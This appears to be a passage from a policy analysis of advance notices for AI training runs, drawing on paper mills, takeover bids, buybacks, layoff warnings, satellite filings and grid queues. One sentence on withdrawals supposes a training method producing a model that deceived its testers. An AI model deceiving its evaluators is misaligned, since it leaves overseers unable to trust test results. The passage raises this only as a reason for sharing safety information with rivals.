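A new paper mill resembles a large training run more than a month of car production does, because it is a single expensive project that a company either completes or drops. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) studied announced expansions in eleven North American pulp and paper industries, using a logit model to estimate how much each feature of a project changes the odds that the company will abandon it.

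A missing date was the clearest sign that a project would be abandoned. The coefficients in the Christensen and Caves supplement imply that the odds of abandonment were about 30 times as high for projects announced without a date, other things being equal. Each unexpected project that rivals announced in the following year raised the odds by about a quarter, or by about 60 per cent when the researchers counted only projects in the same region. Small producers announced more than their share of projects and abandoned more of them, partly because they more often planned to build on new sites.

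Reputation seems to have had little effect. The researchers scored companies' records of finishing announced projects in six ways, and none of the scores reliably predicted whether a company would finish its next one. Their data began in 1977, so they may have missed reputations earned earlier. Still, the result weakens the case for expecting developers to honour AI notices simply to protect their reputations.

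Christensen and Caves found that rivals' announcements led companies to abandon their projects only in the less concentrated industries. In industries dominated by a few producers, unexpected announcements by rivals encouraged companies to complete their own projects. Only a few companies do very large training runs, so a public notice might likewise make rivals more determined to train. The comparison is loose, because a paper mill makes a familiar product for a market of roughly known size, whereas nobody knows how much the next AI model will be worth.

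Products that companies announce long before they exist are called vaporware. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products announced before their release between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 per cent arrived more than three months late. Much of this lateness was probably unintentional. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84 per cent missed their deadline, went over budget or lacked some planned feature, and developers cancelled more than 30 per cent before completion. A regulator that treated every late AI model as a bluff would therefore usually be wrong.

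Investors penalise companies for late products, whatever the reason for the delay. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed deadlines for introducing products and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25 per cent on average, or about $119 million. A company that announces a release date for a model that may not be ready in time risks a similar loss.

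A company might still bluff deliberately. In the model in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established company and a possible rival each have a private opinion of how large the market for a new product will be. To keep the rival out, the established company may falsely announce that it is developing the product. But the announcement can also encourage the rival to develop the same product, because a company that announces a product presumably thinks people will buy it.

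### How rivals would read a training notice

A public notice of a training run could therefore discourage rivals, as in the theoretical game of announcements before market entry, or lead them to imitate it. The effect should depend on what rivals learn from the notice. If they conclude that larger models are still worth building, they have reason to enlarge their own runs, as GM and Ford did with their production plans. If they learn mainly that a competitor has secured chips they cannot get, some may give up or turn to smaller models.

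The same distinction applies to withdrawals. Carmakers built more when a strike hit a rival, but drug companies often cut back when a rival leaves a research race. Krieger (2021) found that they became more likely to drop their own projects that used similar technology, even though they had one fewer competitor. The rival's departure suggested that the technology did not work.

If an AI developer postpones a run because its security is weak, a rival with better security may hurry to take advantage. If it cancels the run because a training method produced a model that deceived its testers, a rival using the same method has reason to check its own model. A safety regulator should therefore want rivals to hear the technical reason for a withdrawal, at least when the danger could affect them too. Rivals who learn only that a competitor has stopped may try to gain ground, as they might if its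 workers were on strike.

### When public notices look like collusion

Notices can also help rivals coordinate, which competition authorities normally try to prevent but some AI developers now want for safety. Under EU law as the European Commission summarises it, a company may generally make a genuinely public announcement on its own initiative. If competitors respond with announcements of their own, however, officials may see a concerted practice, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, without reaching an agreement. Officials need not prove that the companies agreed on a plan, because it can be enough that one company's declaration of its intentions substantially reduced its rivals' uncertainty about what it would do.

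The container case was controversial for this reason. According to *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016), a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, the case departed significantly from the earlier Woodpulp ruling, which also concerned public price announcements. Because the shipping lines settled, no court decided whether the Commission was right.

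Both cases were about prices, whereas a training notice is about investment. However, the European treaty article also prohibits agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. A developer might announce that it will postpone its next run until June if others do the same, and two rivals might publish matching dates within a week. This would closely resemble a round of shipping announcements, even if the companies were acting out of concern for safety. They could ask for an exemption, but would have to show that the restriction brought economic or technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, went no further than necessary and left substantial competition. It would probably be hard to prove all of this for a pause.

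Developers would face less legal risk if a law required the notices and an authority received them, and they could campaign for such a law together. The American settlement allowed the airlines to discuss and advocate legislation while barring them from sharing future fares. It did not allow them to negotiate in detail through the press, and the Department of Justice said that the ban covered press releases. Developers that want to slow down together would therefore be wise to seek a law before they respond to one another's announcements in public.

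Companies would still need to inform investors. In the container case, the shipping line Hamburg Süd excluded general financial information from its commitments. An AI company could similarly report its expected chip spending for the next year without giving the start date or size of any particular run.

### Public or confidential

The argument for public notice is stronger than the two competition cases suggest, because honest announcements help other people plan. An association of logistics companies told the Commission that clearer and more reliable announcements would let customers compare offers and might increase competition between the shipping lines. The Commission agreed that public information about actual prices is useful and objected mainly to announced intentions that a company could revise before anyone bought. Similarly, a customer who delays a purchase for two months because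 of an announced AI model benefits only if the model arrives.

Announcements can also prevent waste. If five companies announce mills in a region that needs two, three of them should drop their plans before building anything. An outsider would count three broken announcements, even though the announcements had saved the cost of three mills. In the game between Alder and Birch, a believable notice from one of them likewise kept both from training at a loss.

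If Alder and Birch file their notices confidentially with a regulator, Alder no longer gains 2 by frightening Birch with a bluff, because Birch never hears of the notice. An empty notice is then not worth even a small fee. Rivals also have nothing to imitate and no dates to match. But the two developers must again guess each other's plans, and will sometimes duplicate each other's work. Customers and the volunteers who fix security holes also get no warning unless the regulator tells them.

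A regulator could instead publish a total, such as the number of operations that all developers plan to use in the next six months. The public could then see whether activity was rising without learning any developer's dates. This works badly with very few developers. If there were only two, each could subtract its own plan from the total and learn the other's exactly. With five, each would learn only the combined plans of the other four, though it could probably guess the largest developer's share.

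It makes sense to decide separately who needs each piece of information. A regulator that has to book testers needs the start date and the estimated compute, which are also the details most useful to rivals. The public needs to know when a model will become available and what precautions to take, but can wait until the developer has a model to release. The airline settlement made a similar distinction when it allowed last ticket dates that airlines advertised to passengers.

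Confidentiality would bind the authority but leave the company free to publicise its own filing, as the start-up with no chips did when it told investors about its notice. To address this, a rule could let the authority publish the withdrawal of any notice that the company had made public. Companies that kept their filings private could still withdraw them privately, but those that had advertised a filing would have to expect investors to learn of its withdrawal.

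## Evidence from takeover, buyback and layoff notices

Competition authorities banned loose announcements or held companies to them, while takeover, securities and labour rules take other approaches. In Britain, a company that publicly considers buying another has 28 days to make a firm offer. If it decides against bidding, it normally cannot bid for six months. In the United States, a company that announces a plan to buy back its own shares need not buy any. An American employer planning a large layoff must warn its workers 60 days ahead, and continual warnings do not meet that duty.

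### Bids that cost little to announce

A takeover bidder tries to buy a company, known as the target, from its shareholders. The UK Takeover Code, which the independent Takeover Panel administers, distinguishes two kinds of announcement. A bidder that announces a firm offer must have the money ready and normally has to go through with it. A bidder that announces a possible offer says only that it is considering one. Before 2011 a bidder could leave a possible offer open for months, in what the Panel calls a "virtual bid".

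The Takeover Panel's *Review of Certain Aspects of the Regulation of Takeover Bids* (2010) explains why this suited bidders. A bidder's announcement unsettled the target at once, even if the bidder had not arranged finance or examined the target's accounts. Some existing shareholders sold, and traders who bet on takeovers bought. The bidder could then press its case with these shareholders directly, while the Code barred the target's board from doing anything that might frustrate an offer. The virtual bidder was therefore better placed than the bluffer in the game between Alder and Birch, because the rules restrained the other side.

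A board could already ask the Panel to set a "put up or shut up" deadline, but many boards hesitated because the request might look defensive. The American food company Kraft's pursuit of Cadbury, a British chocolate maker, forced a review. Kraft announced its interest in September 2009 and took nine weeks to make a formal offer. It won control early in 2010, after a public argument about whether hostile bidders had it too easy.

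### Twenty-eight days to bid or leave

The new rule, set out in the Takeover Panel's *Review of Certain Aspects of the Regulation of Takeover Bids* (2011), took effect on 19 September 2011. A potential bidder has until 5 pm on the 28th day after an announcement first names it to either announce a firm offer or state that it does not intend to bid. The Panel can extend the deadline, but normally does so only if the target's board asks. The deadline applies only once the bidder is publicly named, so the two sides can negotiate for as long as they keep the talks secret.

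A bidder that says it will not bid is normally locked out for six months. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, the Panel can agree to a shorter period, and the bidder can reserve the right to return in certain circumstances, such as when someone else makes a firm offer. Without the lock-out, a bidder could withdraw on day 28 and announce a new possible offer on day 29.

In February 2016, the South African retailer Steinhoff announced a possible offer for Home Retail Group, which the supermarket chain Sainsbury's was already considering buying. Both had until 18 March to decide whether to make a firm offer. On that day Sainsbury's announced one and Steinhoff ended its talks.

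About two thirds of those who commented on the deadline during the consultation raised concerns, mainly that bidders would need more than 28 days to prepare and that some shareholders would therefore never receive an offer. The Panel answered that the deadline would matter little to a bidder the target's board welcomed, since the board could ask for more time, and that other bidders could prepare before making an approach. It refused to grant extensions at the outset because every bidder would then have made its approach conditional on getting one.

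The Panel also limited the main exception to formal sales, in which the target puts itself on the market. Bidders in a formal sale can remain unnamed and face no deadline. A company that merely announces a "strategic review" of its business does not qualify, because the Panel thought exempting such reviews would make the rule too easy to avoid.

### What became of the announced bids

The law firm behind Clifford Chance's *Impact of the UK Takeover Code Reform* (2012) counted the outcomes in the first year.

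| | Firm offer | No offer | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled within the original 28 days | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Given an extension | 12 | 8 | 2 |

Excluding open cases, 27 of 50 approaches led to a firm offer. A few of the others ended because the target became insolvent or sold assets, not because the bidder lost interest. Boards most often obtained a 28-day extension, and extensions of 21 days or less typically led to an offer. The Panel refused no board's request that year, according to Fieldfisher's *Takeover Code changes operating satisfactorily concludes Takeover Panel report* (2013).

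The proportion of possible offers that become firm has varied considerably since. LexisNexis' *Market Standards Trend Report* (2025) counted 42 possible offers in the first half of 2025, of which 19 became firm, 15 ended and eight were still open. The firm offers were 56 per cent of the settled cases, close to the 54 per cent of the first year, but LexisNexis also found that the proportion had more than doubled from an earlier period. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the years before 2011, so it is unclear whether the rule drove out bidders who were never serious. A serious bidder may also walk away after learning something discouraging about the target's accounts.

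There is much better evidence that the rule shortened the uncertainty. Clifford Chance found that the average virtual bid lasted almost half as long as before. *The Impact of Possible-Offer Announcements on the Wealth Effect of Target Firms* (Li and Zhou, 2019) covers 990 British takeovers announced between 2006 and 2016. The longest wait between a possible and a formal offer fell from 1,156 days before the reform to 330 days after it, and many formal offers after the reform came within 50 days. The sample includes only bids that became formal, so it doesn't cover how long targets waited for bidders who gave up.

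The rule also made bidders less likely to reveal their interest before making a firm offer. In Li and Zhou's yearly figures, a possible offer preceded 53 per cent of the takeovers announced from 2007 to 2010, but only 37 per cent of those from 2012 to 2016. After allowing for differences between the companies, they found that a takeover was about 12 percentage points less likely to begin with a possible offer after the reform. The Panel's own review, which Mondaq's *UK Takeover Code Statement on Recent Amendments to the Takeover Code* (2012) summarises, found a similar change. Its figure for takeovers that opened with a firm offer rose from 27 to 41 in a year, while the figure for those that opened after a rumour or an unusual share price movement fell from 46 to 24. The number of bids hardly changed, at 81 against 79.

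Investors therefore hear about fewer bids early, but can take those more seriously. Early news is valuable to them. Li and Zhou found that the target's shares gained about 23 per cent more than expected in the three days around a possible offer.

A gain of that size also tempts people to invent bids. The Code's deadline doesn't punish people who do this, but a fake approach counts as market manipulation under British market abuse law (Mondaq, 2026). The financial regulator encourages companies to check who is behind an approach and whether the offer is genuine before they respond.

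Some bidders now start the 28-day period deliberately. Another Mondaq (2026) article describes seven possible offers made public in 2026 without the target board's support, in the hope that shareholders would press the board to negotiate. These bidders must have their finance in place within the 28 days, because their financial advisers have to confirm that they can pay any cash part of the price. Three of the seven won the board's support. A fourth, Helios, made a hostile offer for CAB Payments just before its deadline. Castlelake lost easyJet to a higher bidder, Railpen walked away from IP Group, and one case was still open at the end of August.

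Only one of the six settled approaches ended with the bidder simply giving up. Seven cases are very few, but the result makes sense, because a leak can expose a bidder that is barely interested, whereas a bidder that volunteers for a 28-day deadline has usually decided that it wants the company.

However, the lock-out does not stop a company from building a large minority stake. The Italian company Safilo had put forward a possible offer for the eyewear company Inspecs, but said it would not bid after another group made a firm offer. Shortly afterwards, it built a 25 per cent holding in Inspecs (Travers Smith, 2026). Safilo could not easily buy the whole company, but the holding gave it a strong say in the company's future.

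### When a statement of intention binds

Kraft's bid caused a second dispute about announcements. During the takeover, Kraft said it expected to keep open Cadbury's Somerdale factory, near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Within days of winning control, Kraft confirmed the closure, and the Panel publicly criticised Kraft.

The 2011 reform tightened the rules on such statements. If a bidder says what it will do with the target after the takeover, the Panel holds it to that plan for 12 months, unless the bidder specified another period or circumstances change materially. Bidders must also disclose their intentions about the target and its employees, so they cannot avoid the rule by staying silent.

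The Panel was disappointed that a significant number of bidders made only general disclosures, for example that they would carry out a strategic review once they owned the company. It warned that if such a bidder then made many workers redundant, it would investigate whether the bidder had already intended to do so when it made the disclosure. If so, the Panel would treat this as a serious breach.

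This warning addresses a problem with any binding statement. If a rule punishes only broken plans, the safest course is to announce a plan that cannot be broken. The Panel instead threatened to compare the statement with what the bidder knew at the time, which would let an honest bidder change its mind later. Enforcing this would require internal records, and a careful bidder might delay its decision until the document was published.

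### Buybacks without a duty to buy

In an open-market buyback, a company buys its own shares on the stock exchange. Its board announces the maximum it may spend or the number of shares it may buy. Investors often infer that managers consider the shares cheap, and the price tends to rise. American law does not require the company to buy anything after the announcement.

Even so, most companies bought most of the shares they had said they would buy. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, studied 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990 and found that companies bought on average 74 to 82 per cent of their target within three years of the announcement. Some companies bought several times their target and others only a small fraction.

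Companies tended to buy more after their share price had fallen and when they had more cash coming in, which suggests that many of those that bought less than they had announced had ordinary reasons. If managers announce a buyback because the shares are cheap, and the announcement raises the price, they have less reason to carry it out. An outsider would count this as a broken plan, although the announcement may have been sincere.

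A doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics by Choubdaran Varnosfaderani offers a related explanation of why some companies buy back no shares and others finish quickly. In this account, managers weigh the cost of leaving the shares undervalued, which grows over time, against the immediate cost of buying them. A company that expects investors to recognise its value soon can therefore wait.

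Some buyback announcements do look misleading. In 2010 Konan Chan, David Ikenberry and two colleagues examined companies whose managers seemed to be under heavy pressure to raise the share price. Investors reacted to these companies' buyback announcements much as they did to others. But the suspect companies bought back fewer shares, and their later performance did not improve as it did at other companies. The researchers concluded that only a limited number of managers had probably used buybacks as cheap talk, and that those who did gained no long-run benefit. Investors' failure to spot the suspect cases on the day is more worrying, because a manager who plans to sell shares soon does not need a long-run benefit.

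The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, responded to such worries by requiring companies, from January 2004, to report their share purchases month by month in their quarterly filings. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, followed 365 programmes announced in 2004 and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before, and did so sooner. The SEC had imposed no penalty for buying nothing, but investors could now see which companies had not bought any shares. The comparison covers a single year of announcements, so part of the improvement may have come from good business conditions.

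Investors also seem to have learned to wait for companies to complete their buybacks. Economists had long observed that companies which announce buybacks outperform the market over the following years. *Timing and Source of Long-Run Returns Following Repurchases* finds that these gains come only after a company announces that it has completed its programme, largely when it announces a further buyback or becomes a takeover target. This is consistent with investors rewarding companies that finish what they announce, but companies that have finished a buyback may simply be healthier than those that have not.

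### Layoff warnings and rolling notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, or WARN Act, requires most American employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice before closing a plant or carrying out a mass layoff. The notice goes to the workers or their union, and to state and local officials. An employer that fails to give it can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

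The penalty thus falls on employers that give too little notice. An employer that gives notice and then lays nobody off owes nothing, so a nervous employer could warn its whole workforce every two months and lay people off whenever it liked. The workers would soon ignore the warnings, as Birch ignores notices when too many announcers are bluffing.

The Department of Labor does not accept "rolling notice", which its regulations describe as routine, periodic notice that an employer gives whether or not a layoff is impending, with the intent to evade the purpose of the Act. A notice must give a date, or a 14-day period, when the job losses are expected to begin. An employer can make a notice conditional on an event, such as losing a major contract, only if the event is definite and would necessarily lead to a layoff less than 60 days later.

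An employer that postpones a layoff must give further notice. If it has announced a layoff for 1 June and moves it to 1 July, it must send a notice with the new date and the reason as soon as possible. If it postpones the layoff by 60 days or more, for example to 1 September, it must give a full new notice, in this case by 3 July. An employer must use the best information it has when it gives notice, but it does not break the law if the notice turns out to be wrong because events later change.

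Compliance has been poor, mainly because many employers give no notice. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the Act appeared to cover about a quarter of the large layoffs and plant closures of 2001. Employers gave notice in only about 36 per cent of those cases. The Department of Labor cannot enforce the Act, so workers who receive no warning have to sue.

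Layoff notices that aren't followed by layoffs are harder to count, because states publish the notices they receive but seldom record what happened next. Still, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the number of workers covered by WARN notices rises before unemployment claims do, which would be unlikely if most notices weren't followed by layoffs.

In 2012, employers came close to sending layoff notices to large numbers of workers, most of whom did not face a layoff. Automatic cuts in federal spending were due on 2 January 2013, and Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor with about 120,000 employees, considered warning most of them. The Department of Labor advised contractors that such notices were unnecessary and would be inappropriate, because nobody knew which contracts the cuts would affect or whether they would happen. The White House budget office then said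 that the government would cover certain legal costs if contractors later had to lay people off without notice. Lockheed Martin dropped the idea, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months.

In this case, the government had to do more than forbid blanket notices. The company wanted to send them because it feared having to pay if it gave no notice, and it dropped the plan once someone else agreed to bear part of that risk.

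### Which device worked on which problem

None of these systems imposes a fine simply for dropping a plan. A bidder that walks away loses time, an employer that postpones a layoff has to send another notice, and a company that abandons a buyback may lose some of its investors' trust.

The deadline greatly reduced the time that British targets spent under threat after 2011, and the number of bids did not fall in the first year. But in both of the periods counted, nearly half of the settled possible offers still came to nothing, so the deadline limited the harm an unserious bidder could do but did not reliably keep such bidders out. It also mattered that the power to extend the deadline belonged to the target, the party that delay would hurt. Under an AI rule, a regulator would need to hold that power.

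The lock-out stops a bidder from renewing its threat as soon as the deadline has passed. It is a weak punishment for bluffing, because a company that never wanted the target loses nothing when it cannot bid for six months. It can also make a serious bidder lose the deal if that bidder needed another fortnight to raise the money. No statistics separate the effect of the lock-out from that of the deadline.

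Reputation held companies to their buyback announcements more than the paper mills' record of abandoned projects would suggest. A listed company has reason to keep its word because it faces the same market every day and will probably want to announce another buyback. But investors could not tell which announcements were suspect when they were made, and companies followed through more after the SEC made purchases visible. A company has less reason to follow through if it plans only one announcement or if investors cannot see what it does afterward.

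The WARN Act bans rolling notice, meaning layoff warnings repeated so often that they tell workers nothing. The ban probably helps keep notices specific, although the main evidence is that rolling notice seems rare. It could not make employers give notice, and the large gap in compliance shows that missing notices were the Act's more serious failure.

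## Evidence from filings that hold a place in a queue: satellites and power grids

An empty takeover bid or layoff warning mostly harms the people who receive it, but an empty filing that also reserves something scarce harms everyone who files later. Governments file to reserve satellite orbits and frequencies, and energy developers file to reserve connections to the power grid. For years both could file cheaply and withdraw at little or no cost, and a large share of the projects they filed for never went ahead.

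### How a satellite filing holds a place

A communications satellite needs a radio frequency that its neighbours are not using. If it is geostationary, it also needs a position on the ring about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, runs the filing system. Companies cannot file directly, so a government files the planned orbit and frequencies for them. Any government that files later must coordinate with the earlier one, which means negotiating until the two systems will not interfere. The earlier filing has priority, so a satellite that has not been built can come ahead of one that is ready to launch.

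For a long time this priority was free, and governments filed for far more satellites than anyone would build, as GlobaLex's *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* describes. In the best-known case, Tonga filed for 16 geostationary positions in the late 1980s, kept six after other countries objected, and leased positions to foreign operators through its company Tongasat.

Satellites that nobody is likely to build are called paper satellites. Lyall (1996), in *Paralysis by Phantom*, warned that they could paralyse the whole procedure. ITU staff had to process the filings even for paper satellites that blocked nobody's orbit. According to Via Satellite's *Paper Satellites* (2000), this slowed down the filings for real satellites.

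### Contracts, fees and a seven-year limit

In 1997 the ITU's members agreed to require proof that a satellite was under way. A government had to name the manufacturer and the launch company and give the delivery and launch dates. Via Satellite (2004) reported that this had little impact on the backlog. One weakness is that the proof can come late. Under the current rules, as an ITU circular sets them out, a government has seven years to bring its satellite into use and can wait until the end of that period to provide these details, so a filing for a satellite that no one is building can hold its place for seven years.

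The ITU then began to charge for processing filings. Its officials wanted the fees to deter paper satellites, but the member states, which regard filing as a sovereign matter, insisted that the fees only recover costs. The fees were modest. In March 2003, 28 late payments came to 273,064 Swiss francs, or about 9,750 francs each, according to Via Satellite (2003). A government that doesn't pay loses the filing but still owes the money, so the charge is a fee rather than a deposit.

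The ITU noted a "marked reduction" in requests in 2002, when its satellite filing fees took effect, and the backlog fell from 154 weeks to 129. Governments also withdrew many older filings, some presumably to avoid the fees. But some governments had rushed to file before the fees began, which would have reduced requests in 2002 even if the fees deterred nobody. The ITU had also become more efficient, which could have shortened the backlog. The fees probably helped, but these figures do not show by how much.

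The seven-year limit instead removes filings already made. If the satellite is not in use by the deadline, or the paperwork is missing, the ITU cancels the filing. For years, however, governments could keep entries in the ITU's master register for satellites that were not operating. In 2009 the ITU asked them to remove these entries and investigated suspect cases. GlobaLex reports that governments or the ITU removed 145 satellite networks, 45 per cent of those investigated. The ITU presumably started with the most doubtful entries, so the share of unused networks in the whole register was probably lower.

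The ITU can be strict about the deadline. Luxembourg asked for more time to deploy a constellation called Cleosat, and Papua New Guinea for a satellite linked to the operator Intelsat, both citing delays beyond their control. The ITU's regulations board refused both requests, according to Advanced Television's *ITU toughens up on late satellites*. The board has reason to be strict even with an unlucky operator, because others cannot use a place in orbit while that operator holds it.

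### Constellations of thousands

The deadline suited single satellites better than constellations, the large groups of satellites in low orbit that provide internet access. An operator could bring a constellation of thousands into use, and keep its priority for all of them, by launching one satellite.

In 2019 the ITU's members therefore adopted deployment milestones for constellations in the most contested frequency bands. After the seven years, an operator has two more years to deploy 10 per cent of its satellites, five to deploy half, and seven to deploy them all. If it misses the first milestone, its constellation is limited to ten times the number of satellites it has deployed by then. The limit is twice the number deployed for a missed second milestone, and the number itself for a missed third. If a government has filed for 10,000 satellites and the operator has deployed 600 at the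 first milestone, the filing shrinks to 6,000, and nobody has to decide whether the original figure was a bluff.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American operators, also requires money. Under rules it adopted in 2015, a company must post a bond within 30 days of receiving a licence and forfeits it if it does not launch on schedule. For a constellation, the amount grows with the number of days D since the FCC granted the licence:

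bond = $1 million + $4 million × D ÷ 2,192

The bond reaches its maximum of $5 million after six years. A company that gives up its licence after two years loses about $2.3 million, so a company with doubts saves money by giving it up early. For a single geostationary satellite, the bond rises to $3 million over five years.

The bond amounts do not depend on the size of the constellation. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. A $5 million bond would come to $5 per satellite, which could hardly affect how many satellites a company requests.

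Governments have also filed for enormous constellations with the ITU, including Rwanda for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021 and China for about 200,000 in December 2025. *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) counted filings for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022, far more than anyone expects operators to launch. Contracts, fees and the seven-year limit were all in place by then, so they did not stop speculative filings for constellations.

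It is too early to judge the milestones. Rwanda's filing reaches its first milestone in 2030, when the operator would need more than 30,000 satellites in orbit to keep the full number. Until then, later filers must take the whole constellation into account.

### Waiting to connect a power plant

In the United States, a company that wants to build a large power plant must ask the local grid company or regional grid operator for a connection. Engineers study how the plant would affect the grid, then decide which lines and substations need upgrading and who pays for them. These terms are set out in a contract called an interconnection agreement. The list of projects going through these studies is the interconnection queue.

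Grid companies used to study requests one at a time in order of arrival. Developers had good reason to file early and often, because a study was the best way to find out what a connection would cost at a particular site. A developer planning one project might file for several sites and keep the cheapest. Many of these requests were honest attempts to learn the cost, but engineers had to study each one as if the developer would build the plant.

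The queue for grid connections grew until the engineers could not keep up. They completed 2,179 studies in 2022 and issued 68 per cent of them late, according to *Improvements to Generator Interconnection Procedures and Agreements* (2024), an order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the transmission grid. Plants built in 2022 had typically waited about five years, compared with about two in the 2000s.

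Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles the national queue figures each year. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the latest edition, from July 2026, developers had built only 13 per cent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and had withdrawn 75 per cent, by the end of 2025. The queue still held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of proposed plants and batteries. *Queued Up*, the laboratory's previous edition (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), gives the capacity of all American power plants as about 1,320 GW.

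Even a signed agreement is a weak promise. Rand and colleagues followed 3,805 agreements signed between 2000 and 2021. By the end of 2024, 49 per cent of the projects were running, developers had withdrawn 36 per cent, and the rest were pending or on hold.

Not all these withdrawals are bluffs. A developer also needs land, permits, equipment, loans and a buyer for the electricity, and any of these can fall through. Sometimes the engineers' study reveals a cost that makes the project unprofitable.

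### How one withdrawal spreads

In a hypothetical example, three solar farms of 100 megawatts (MW) each, called North, East and West, apply to connect to the grid in the same area. Together they need a new line costing $60 million, and each has to pay $20 million.

West withdraws. The engineers repeat their study and find that the other two still need the line, so North and East now owe $30 million each. East's lenders had agreed to no more than $25 million, so East withdraws as well. North then faces the full $60 million and withdraws too. Any developer further back in the queue whose study assumed the line would exist has to wait for a new study.

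If the line had been needed only with all three farms, West's withdrawal would instead have saved North and East $20 million each. The harm depends on what the remaining projects shared with the one that left, and on when it left. Rand and colleagues found that more than a third of the withdrawals in 2024 came in the last two phases, when the most studies depend on a project, but they had phase data for only a third of withdrawn projects.

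### Charges that rise with each stage

FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, made grid companies study connection requests in groups, called clusters, and changed what developers must show and pay. FERC says the aim is a queue that contains only projects likely to be built. Grid companies must also publish maps of where the grid has room, so that developers can learn roughly what they need to know before they apply.

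A developer now pays a study deposit of $35,000 plus $1,000 per MW for plants between 20 and 80 MW, $150,000 for plants up to 200 MW, and $250,000 for larger ones, according to JD Supra's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*. The developer also pays a "commercial readiness" deposit of twice that amount, which it gets back if it owes no penalty. There is also a nonrefundable application fee of $5,000 (Troutman Pepper, 2024). North would therefore pay $455,000 when it applied.

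The developer must also show that it controls at least 90 per cent of the site when it applies, and all of it before the final study. An option to buy or lease the land is enough, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *FERC Issues Sweeping, Landmark Reforms to Generator Interconnection Processes*. A developer can use the same land for several requests only if the site is large enough for all of them. That makes duplicate requests more expensive, though a developer with cheap options on five sites can still file five requests.

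PNM, a utility in New Mexico, has adopted the order's standard text, which includes the scale of withdrawal penalties. In this table, West's share of the study costs is $100,000, and its share of the new line is still $20 million.

| When West withdraws | Penalty | Amount for West |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first study begins | None | $0 |
| During the first study, or after its report | Twice its share of the study costs | $200,000 |
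| During or after a repeat study | 5% of its upgrade costs | $1 million |
| During or after the final study, before signing | 10% of its upgrade costs | $2 million |
| After signing, or if it never begins operating | 20% of its upgrade costs | $4 million |

Once the first study has begun, the penalty is never less than the study deposit, which would be $150,000 for West.

A developer can withdraw without charge in three cases. The first is when its withdrawal has no material effect on the cost or timing of other projects in the cluster. The second is when a repeat study has raised its upgrade costs by more than 25 per cent, and the third is when the final study has more than doubled them compared with the cluster study. East's costs rose by 50 per cent when West left, so East can leave without charge after the repeat study. The charge therefore falls on the project that started the chain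 of withdrawals, not on those that followed.

The grid company uses the penalties first to pay for studies of the projects that stay, and then to offset any increase in their upgrade costs that the withdrawals caused. It returns anything left over to the developers that withdrew. The penalties do not fully compensate the remaining projects, since West would pay at most $4 million towards a $20 million increase for North and East.

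In the game between Alder and Birch, a deposit gave a developer a reason to finish a run that it should have stopped. The same incentive exists in power-grid queues, but it is weak. A solar developer that has doubts after signing an agreement can lose $4 million by leaving, but it avoids paying $20 million for the line and far more for the solar farm. An AI developer that finds a flaw just before release has already paid for nearly all of the training, so it saves little by stopping.

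### Whether the grid rules are working

The US interconnection queue has shrunk since it peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, and developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, attributes much of the decline to reforms at the regional grid operators. The seven operators' queues fell by 460 GW between 2023 and 2026. The reforms in California, New York and PJM's region, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, contributed most.

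The best evidence that the new rules changed behaviour is that developers now give up sooner. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a firm that supplies the Berkeley laboratory with data, counted 1,319 withdrawals in the first half of 2026. The withdrawn projects had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those withdrawn in 2025 and 40 for those withdrawn in 2024. PJM itself removed 353 of the projects because developers had not resubmitted them under its new process. Those requests dated from 2022 and 2023 and would have raised the median, so the median for developers who chose to leave was probably below 21 months.

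PJM's experience is less encouraging about the early stages. PJM (2026) reports that 32 projects in the first group under its new process withdrew in the six months after the studies began, 67 in the six months after the first decision point, and 83 in the six months after the second. Only seven withdrew between late December 2025 and June 2026, after agreements were signed. The withdrawn projects had spent an average of 536 days in the process. These counts reflect PJM's own version of the rules and include projects that had applied when filing was cheaper.

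Other changes could explain part of the decline. A 2025 tax law cut support for wind and solar power, and Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* identifies it as a likely cause of the withdrawals late that year. Very large clusters of projects in the central United States also reached the points where developers must decide whether to continue. Proposed gas plants, which the tax change did not hurt, grew in number while proposed solar and wind projects declined. The Berkeley researchers think it is too early to fully understand the effects of Order 2023.

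### Data centres that apply in several places

Order 2023 covers plants that supply electricity, but data centre developers have created a similar problem on the demand side. A developer that needs 500 MW for one data centre might apply to five utilities and build wherever it gets power first. Planners would then see 2,500 MW of demand, and might build lines for 2,000 MW that nobody will use.

In August 2026 the queue at the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 GW, about 90 per cent of them from data centres. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that much of this load would never come to Texas, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

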